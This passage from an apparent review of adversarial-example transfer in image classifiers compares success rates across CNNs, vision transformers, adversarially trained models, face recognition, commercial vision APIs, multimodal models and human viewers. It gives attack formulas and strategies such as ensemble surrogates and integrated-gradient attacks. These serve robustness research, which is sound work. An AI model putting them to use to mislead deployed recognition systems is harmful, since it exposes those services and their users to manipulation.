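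*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. Attacks on pixel values transferred between the networks, but attacks that directly altered a network's internal activations hardly did. Both results are consistent with superposition. If one network's feature directions are a rotated copy of another's, the angles between features are the same in both networks, and so are the most effective pixel changes. But because of the rotation, a change made directly to one network's activations would point the wrong way in the other. The results also fit any other explanation in which the networks respond similarly to images but represent them differently internally.

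### Models trained on different data

According to all the explanations, attacks should transfer between models trained on different images from the same source. Szegedy and colleagues observed this with networks trained on separate halves of MNIST.

The accounts differ more in what they predict for models trained on photographs from different sources. Gradient alignment and boundary distances can help predict transfer once they have been measured on both models, but they don't explain in advance how a change of data will affect them. If shared non-robust features cause transfer, attacks should transfer only to the extent that the same fragile patterns predict the same classes in both collections. Suppose the cat photographs in one collection come mostly from a camera that leaves a faint texture. Networks trained on that collection could learn to associate the texture with cats, and an attack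 that adds it should fail on networks trained on other collections. On the superposition account, transfer should also fall if the collections differ in which concepts tend to occur together, even if every pattern predicts its class equally well in both, because the networks would then arrange their features differently.

None of the experiments above tests these predictions on ordinary photographs. Stevinson and colleagues changed which classes occur together, but the surrogate and target in each pair learned from the same kind of data. Li and colleagues kept the photographs the same and changed the training task. Mamede and colleagues come closest, with deepfake detectors that differ in architecture and in the generators whose images they trained on. They found that testing a detector against a single surrogate, or averaging over surrogates, can substantially understate its vulnerability.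 Some transfer across training sets wouldn't show whether the predictions hold, though, because different generators may leave similar traces in their images.

A more direct test would use networks of one architecture and two collections of photographs with the same classes. Researchers would train some pairs of networks on separate samples from the same collection and other pairs on samples from different collections, then compare how well attacks transfer in each case. They could also extend the wrong-label experiment by training a network on perturbations made with the first collection and testing it on clean photographs from the second. High accuracy would mean that the patterns help to classify photographs in both collections. If attacks still failed to transfer between networks trained on different collections, the cause would have to be how the networks use those patterns. Comparing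 the angles between the networks' class directions would then show whether superposition could be responsible.

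## Which systems transferred attacks reach

A transferred attack can fail because the target is robust on the image, so no change within the budget would cause a misclassification. It can also fail when such a change exists but the attack on the surrogate didn't produce it. Running a white-box attack on the same target with the same budget can often show which reason applies. If the white-box attack succeeds, the target isn't robust on that image and the transferred attack was too weak. This check matters more as the target becomes less like the surrogate.

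### Between convolutional networks and transformers

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) tested every pairing of seven ImageNet networks in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, using ε = 0.062 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 16 on a 0-to-255 scale. For each pair, they took 1,000 images that both networks labelled correctly, ran FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM on the surrogate, and reported the result for the attack that transferred best. The networks were ResNets, vision transformers (ViTs) and Big Transfer models (BiTs), which are convolutional networks first trained on a larger photograph collection. Each target in the table is a larger member of one of these three families.

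| Surrogate | ResNet-152 | BiT-152 | ViT-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 86.7% | 24.4% | 18.8% |
| BiT-50 | 18.7% | 24.9% | 8.4% |
| ViT-B | 40.1% | 27.4% | 89.1% |

(One passage of the paper swaps surrogates and targets when it describes its table, but its own examples fit the direction given here.)

Attack success falls from 86.7% to 18.8% when the target is a transformer instead of a ResNet, but architecture can't be the only cause. Images made on ViT-B misled ResNet-152 more than twice as often as images made on BiT-50 did, although BiT-50 is a convolutional network like the target. Attacks made on the ViTs also transfer poorly to BiT-152 even though both were first trained on a larger image collection, so sharing that step doesn't make networks alike. Image size matters too, since images made on ViT-L at 224 × 224 pixels misled a 512 × 512 version of the same design only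 64.5% of the time.

These failures don't come from robust targets. White-box PGD and MI-FGSM, with the same budget, reduced the accuracy of all seven networks to zero.

In tests on smaller networks trained on CIFAR-10, images made on a ResNet-56 with a perturbation size of about 8/255 misled an independently trained copy 85.9% of the time and a deeper ResNet 87.2% of the time. The rate fell to 22.5% on BiT-50 and 9.0% on ViT-B. Most of the drop in transfer therefore comes from changing the model family, and very little from changing the random initialization or the depth.

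Low transfer between two networks might mean that few perturbations mislead both. To find out, Mahmood and colleagues attacked a defence that picks either a ViT-L or a BiT at random for each image. Their white-box attack adds the two input gradients and steps along the sign of the sum:

$$x^{(n+1)} = x^{(n)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(a_1 \nabla_x J_{\text{BiT}} + a_2\, \varphi \odot \nabla_x J_{\text{ViT}}\right)$$

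The numbers a₁ and a₂ balance the two networks, and φ weights each pixel value by the transformer's attention to it. On ImageNet the attack succeeded 91.8% of the time. Because the defence chooses a network at random, that figure is roughly the average of the success rates on the two networks. The two rates therefore add up to about 183.6%, so at least 83.6% of the images must mislead both networks. Ordinary attacks between the same two networks transferred 26.3% of the time in one direction and 13.5% in the other.

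Most images thus have perturbations that mislead both families of networks, but an attack that follows one network's gradient usually misses them.

### Stronger attacks across the two families

In *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, Ma, Li and colleagues tried to close the gap with their own attack, MIG, which uses a different gradient. They used ε = 16, 25 steps and 5,000 images that the surrogates labelled correctly. The targets were three convolutional networks and five transformers. DeiT-B, the last surrogate in the table, is a transformer.

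| Surrogate | Attack | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-19 | FGSM | 35.1% | 21.3% |
| VGG-19 | MI-FGSM | 48.4% | 22.2% |
| VGG-19 | MIG | 85.1% | 50.6% |
| Inception v4 | FGSM | 34.6% | 19.7% |
| Inception v4 | MI-FGSM | 48.9% | 26.9% |
| Inception v4 | MIG | 87.1% | 63.0% |
| DeiT-B | FGSM | 33.5% | 37.3% |
| DeiT-B | MI-FGSM | 51.1% | 68.0% |
| DeiT-B | MIG | 81.2% | 89.9% |

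With VGG-19 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM beats FGSM by 13 points on convolutional targets but by less than one point on transformers. With this surrogate, momentum seems to help mostly against other convolutional networks.

MIG replaces the input gradient with integrated gradients, a method for measuring how much each pixel value contributes to a prediction. If f is the network's output for a class and b is a black image, the entry for pixel value i is

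$$(x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(b + \xi(x - b))}{\partial x_i}\, d\xi$$

In their MIG attack, Ma and colleagues approximate integrated gradients with 20 points between the black image and the current one, then add momentum. They attribute MIG's better transfer to the fact that two networks with the same output for every input also have the same integrated gradients, even if they compute that output differently. But such networks also have the same ordinary input gradients, because a network's outputs across all inputs determine its derivative, so this property can't explain why MIG transfers better.

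A simpler explanation is that MIG averages gradients over brightness levels. When b is black, the 20 points are copies of the image at 5%, 10% and so on up to 100% brightness, and the factor in front of the integral is never negative. Each step therefore uses the sign of the average gradient over these copies, which makes MIG closely similar to the scale-invariant method.

MIG needs 500 gradients per image, compared with 25 for MI-FGSM in the same test. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, MIG images made on a ResNet-50 misled ViT 24.8% of the time, slightly less often than M-DI-FGSM images, which need only one gradient per step. Much of MIG's lead in the table may therefore come from comparing it with attacks that don't average gradients.

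Adding a transformer to the surrogates is a simpler remedy. The next table gives MIG's success when it averages the logits of two surrogates. MNASNet is a small convolutional network, and DeiT-T and DeiT-S are smaller versions of DeiT-B. The table's averages leave out one of the five transformer targets.

| Surrogates | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-19 and MNASNet | 91.0% | 67.4% |
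| DeiT-T and DeiT-S | 84.0% | 95.2% |
| VGG-19 and DeiT-S | 90.1% | 92.2% |

An attacker who doesn't know the target's family loses very little by using one surrogate from each family. Making the two perturbations separately and then combining them lowered the overall success rate for VGG-19 and DeiT-S from 91.3% to 81.7%. This fits the result with the random defence, where the attack had to look for changes that raise both losses at once.

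### Modern adversarially trained networks

Transformers are vulnerable, and the low success rates against them are due to weak attacks. Results on adversarially trained networks are harder to interpret because these networks do resist some white-box attacks.

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested transferred attacks on defended models from RobustBench, a public ranking of such models. They used 5,000 ImageNet images and set ε = 4, a quarter of the usual budget in transfer experiments. The surrogate was an ordinary WideResNet-50-2. For comparison, the table includes AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks run directly on the target.

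| Adversarially trained target | AutoAttack | MI-FGSM | DI-FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

With the same budget, both transferred attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time on an ordinary ResNet-50, but they almost always fail on the adversarially trained one. This is partly because that model is more robust, since AutoAttack, which attacks it directly, misleads it on only 43.8% of the images. But MI-FGSM misleads it on just 1.7%, so it also misses about 96% of the images that the direct attack shows to be vulnerable.

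Larger budgets and longer runs help only a little. In another set of runs, ε was apparently 16, judging by the high success rates on the ordinary ResNet-50. MI-FGSM succeeded 88.8% of the time on that network but only 10.5% of the time on the defended one. Taking five times as many steps raised the rate on the defended network only to 12.7%.

These results also help explain why every weak attack in the 2026 benchmark scored about 40% on an adversarially trained model. Djilani and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changes the model's prediction, so mistakes on clean images don't add to the rate. Their adversarially trained ResNet-50 has a RobustBench accuracy of 35.0% under AutoAttack. If AutoAttack's 43.8% success rate covers only images the network first labelled correctly, its clean accuracy is about 35.0/0.562, or 62%. A test that counted every wrong label would then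 give this network a score of about 38% before any attack. The benchmark may have used a different model, but the calculation makes it more likely that most of the benchmark's 40% came from errors on clean images.

A model's white-box robustness only roughly predicts its resistance to transferred attacks. The ResNet-18 in the table is the easiest of the five to attack directly, yet transferred images fooled it no more often than they fooled the two larger networks trained the same way. The clearest exception is a model that combines an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one. RobustBench ranks it second against AutoAttack, but MI-FGSM and DI-FGSM fooled it more often than they fooled networks with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suggest that its ordinary network shares weaknesses with ordinary surrogates.

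### Why a robust surrogate may matter

A surrogate more like the target should help if transferred attacks miss most of the vulnerable images because they follow the wrong gradients. Djilani and colleagues compared an ordinary WideResNet-101-2 with an adversarially trained one as surrogates. The adversarially trained surrogate raised success on robust targets by 6.4 points, averaged across all the attacks they tested, some of which also query the target. It lowered success on an ordinary ResNet-50 by an average of 35 points.

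Ghost networks, for example, is an attack that uses no queries and randomly alters the surrogate's internal connections. Switching to the robust surrogate raised its success on Swin-L from 0.5% to 8.2% but lowered it on the ordinary ResNet-50 from 49.4% to 18.0%. AutoAttack misled Swin-L on 26.0% of the images, so the transferred attack's success rate there rose from about a fiftieth of AutoAttack's to almost a third.

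They then measured the cosine similarity between the surrogates' and targets' input gradients on 1,000 images. The gradients of robust targets aligned better with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures differed. But transfer also depends on the size of the target's gradient, which the choice of surrogate can't change. If adversarial training has made that gradient small, even a perfectly aligned attack will gain little. This would explain why robust surrogates raise the success rate a good deal in relative terms, though most attempts still fail.

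The alignment result is only a correlation, but it agrees with the earlier finding that adversarially trained networks are sensitive to similar parts of the input. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is robust faces a trade-off, because the surrogate that works best on one kind of target does badly on the other.

### A face-recognition challenge

Systems outside the laboratory differ from a surrogate in several ways, including training data, image processing and the form of their output. In the MCS 2018 challenge, competitors made targeted attacks on a face-recognition network they couldn't inspect. They had to alter five photographs of one person so that the network identified them as a specific other person.

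*Evaluation of Momentum Diverse Input Iterative Fast Gradient Sign Method* (Milton, 2018) describes a competition entry that used M-DI-FGSM with a DenseNet surrogate. Milton trained the surrogate on about a million face images from the organisers. His random transformations included cropping, blurring, rotation and contrast changes, a broader set than the resizing and padding in the original attack. There was no fixed ε, but each altered image had to score above 0.95 on a measure of structural similarity to the original.

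The entry came 14th among 132 teams, with a score of 1.404 against 1.407 for the baseline (lower is better). This 0.2% improvement is very little evidence for Milton's claim that the method is effective. Face-recognition networks usually turn each face into a vector and compare faces by the distance between their vectors. If the score is such a distance between vectors of length one, two vectors at right angles would be √2, or about 1.414, apart. The altered faces would then have been hardly closer to the chosen person than a stranger's face.

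A real system accepts or rejects a match at some threshold, so a distance also doesn't give a success rate. Without a white-box attack on the same network, we can't tell from the result whether the network was robust or the surrogate was poor. The ranking shows only that M-DI-FGSM was competitive with other entries under these rules.

### Commercial image services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) sent adversarial images to Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun. They made the images from 200 photographs in ten ImageNet classes, using nine attacks on surrogate models that differed in depth, training data and training method. The attacks included FGSM and PGD but none that used momentum or diverse inputs, so the study didn't test the methods that transferred best between public networks.

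Scoring the answers was difficult because a commercial service returns several labels with confidence scores, from a much larger vocabulary than ImageNet's. For a photograph of a baseball, one service might put "sports" first and "baseball" third. Mao and colleagues listed by hand which of each service's labels were acceptable for each class. They counted an attack as successful if no acceptable label scored above a threshold of 50% for Google and Amazon, or 10% for Baidu and Alibaba.

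The table gives average success over all attacks with ResNet surrogates. The second column is for random noise, which raises or lowers every pixel value by exactly 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 on a scale from 0 to 255. Up to 1,000 random patterns were tried on each image, stopping when one misled the surrogate.

| Service | Average over attacks | Noise selected on the surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- |
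| Google | 23.2% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 36.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 25.4% |

These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the services, because the thresholds and lists of acceptable labels differ. Mao and colleagues also warn against such a ranking. The averages also mix strong attacks with weak ones. In a regression on the ResNet results, FGSM was about seven points above PGD, and with VGG surrogates the gap was about 15 points. One-step attacks thus transferred better than their iterative versions to commercial services, as they had in the first transfer experiments.

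The same regression for VGG surrogates gives a rough estimate of how well a better choice of attack and surrogate would work. Adding its terms for FGSM and VGG-16 gives about 45% on Google and 29% on Amazon. These are fitted values, not measurements, but they suggest that Amazon's low average is due to weak attacks at least as much as to the service's robustness.

The noise results are harder to interpret. Success correlated strongly with the perturbation's Euclidean length (above 0.8) and less with its largest pixel change (at most 0.41). Mao and colleagues conclude that longer perturbations transfer better within the same per-pixel limit, which supports the view that BIM transfers poorly partly because it leaves some of its budget unused. But noise of 25 steps is well beyond the usual budget, and it could succeed just by making photographs harder to recognise. Comparing the selected patterns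 with unselected noise of the same size would settle this. If both did equally well, the 39.1% on Google would measure sensitivity to noise and be little evidence of weaknesses shared with the surrogate.

On a second task, classifying faces as male or female, average error rates on three of the services ranged from 2.8% to 11.7%, mostly lower than on the first task. These rates are easier to interpret because, with only two possible answers, matching labels is not a problem. All the measurements are from 2022 or earlier, and a provider can replace the model behind a service at any time.

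### Models that describe images

Commercial models that process images and text differ even more from an ordinary classifier, because they answer in sentences. Transferred attacks may still succeed on them more often than the figures for image services suggest. The long targeted runs in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment* succeeded about 85% of the time on six such models, far better than anything in the 2022 study. But the two studies' attacks differ too much in strength for the comparison to show that newer models are more vulnerable.

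The two kinds of success rate also measure different things. An attack on a classifier succeeds if the classifier returns the chosen class, but for a written description, someone must decide how closely it has to match the chosen content. A description that mentions both the original object and the chosen one could count as a success under a loose rule and a failure under a strict one. Researchers can check for this by applying the same rule to descriptions of the clean images and of equally noisy images.

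A high average success rate over six models can hide one that resists the attack. With 100 image pairs per model, a success rate near 85% has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the test could easily detect large differences between models but not small ones. The test also can't show how an adversarially trained model of this kind would behave. Djilani and colleagues left such systems out of their tests and say that work on making them robust is still at an early stage.

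### Human viewers

People are the hardest case, since an adversarial example is by definition an image whose content a person still recognises, so transfer to people has to mean something weaker than a wrong label. In 2018, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that perturbations computed on an ensemble of convolutional networks influenced people who saw each image for less than a tenth of a second. Viewers had to choose between two classes, such as spider and snake. In one condition the image showed neither, but their choices leaned towards the class the perturbation favoured.

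Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit in *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception* (2023). They showed people two altered versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People picked the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when the perturbations were small. The perturbations influenced this forced choice but did not make people mistake a vase for a cat.

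Such a bias can be real and still have almost no effect on ordinary recognition. Suppose a person's evidence for one of two answers varies randomly between viewings, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. If the picture favours neither answer, a perturbation that shifts the evidence by 0.05 changes the split from 50:50 to 52:48. Detecting that reliably takes thousands of answers, because the standard error after 2,500 answers is still one percentage point. For a clear picture, where the evidence for the correct answer averages three units, the same shift towards the wrong answer raises the error rate only from about 1.3 to 1.6 per thousand viewings. White-box PGD, by contrast, made the ImageNet networks that Mahmood and colleagues tested mislabel every image they had previously got right.

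Attacked images may bias people toward the chosen class even if people and networks don't use the same hidden patterns. Perturbations made on large ensembles can contain visible traces of that class, such as a faint outline of a cat, and people may respond to the outline as they would to a drawing. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask viewers to describe the perturbation by itself, then test whether the bias remains for perturbations in which nobody can identify the chosen class.
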